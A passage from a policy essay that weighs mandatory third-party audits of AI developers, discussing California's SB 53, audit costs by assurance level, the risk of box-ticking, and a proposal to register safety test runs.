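*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". Hiring an auditor also leaves open what the auditor may read, check and publish. An auditor who can read test logs, choose which claims to check and publish her objections could make some claims traceable, at least for herself. One who reviews a company's written policies would only produce another document. Companies could sign contracts in the less than four weeks between the announcement and the deadline, but an AAL-2 audit would take them well into 2027.

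### The case for and against mandates

Supporters of mandates argue that voluntary disclosure leaves the choice to the companies with the most to hide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group also quotes a California policy report that compares AI companies with tobacco firms, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence. The group has reason to stress the law's weaknesses because it opposes adopting SB 53 as the national standard, but an Attorney General who sees only a company's summaries would still have trouble spotting a misleading one.

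Careful companies could benefit too, since one company's accident can damage the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Governments have often acted only after a disaster. After a toxic drug killed more than 100 people in 1937, for example, the US began requiring new medicines to be approved before sale. Brundage and colleagues hope to have audits in place before AI has a comparable disaster, but they don't recommend a particular legal mandate.

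Critics' most serious worry is box-ticking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The organisation warns that badly designed assessments could protect AI companies more than people. A law requiring a complete log for every published refusal rate could fail in the same way, because a developer could comply by running an easy test and logging it perfectly.

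Better drafting would help only partly, because testing is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Traditional standards also take years to update, while AI abilities can change within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standards with fixed goals and flexible methods. This approach relies more on auditors' judgement, so their independence matters more.

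Mandates could also reduce disclosure. Anthropic's cards describe individual failures and uncertain results that no California rule requires it to disclose. If every extra detail could lead to a penalty, its lawyers might cut the cards to the legal minimum. Nobody has yet shown that SB 53 has had this effect, and the law's good-faith exemption should limit this risk. Lawmakers could reduce the danger further by protecting developers that promptly correct their own mistakes.

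Cost is a good reason not to audit every developer, but it matters much less for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53. For a start-up with revenue of $5 million, even the cheapest audit would cost 6%. A revenue threshold solves most of the cost problem, unless large customers start demanding audits from small suppliers. It also leaves out small developers with dangerous models, a possibility SB 53 acknowledges.

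A narrower mandate would avoid many of these objections. Lawmakers could require large developers to register each test run that might support a published safety claim and to keep its record for five years, the period SB 53 already sets for redacted information. Developers wouldn't have to publish the prompts or hire an auditor straight away, and storing text logs is cheap. A dishonest company could still leave a run out of the register, but its employees would know and could report it. The 2,000 answers would still exist if auditors, regulators or courts later had reason to question the 94%.
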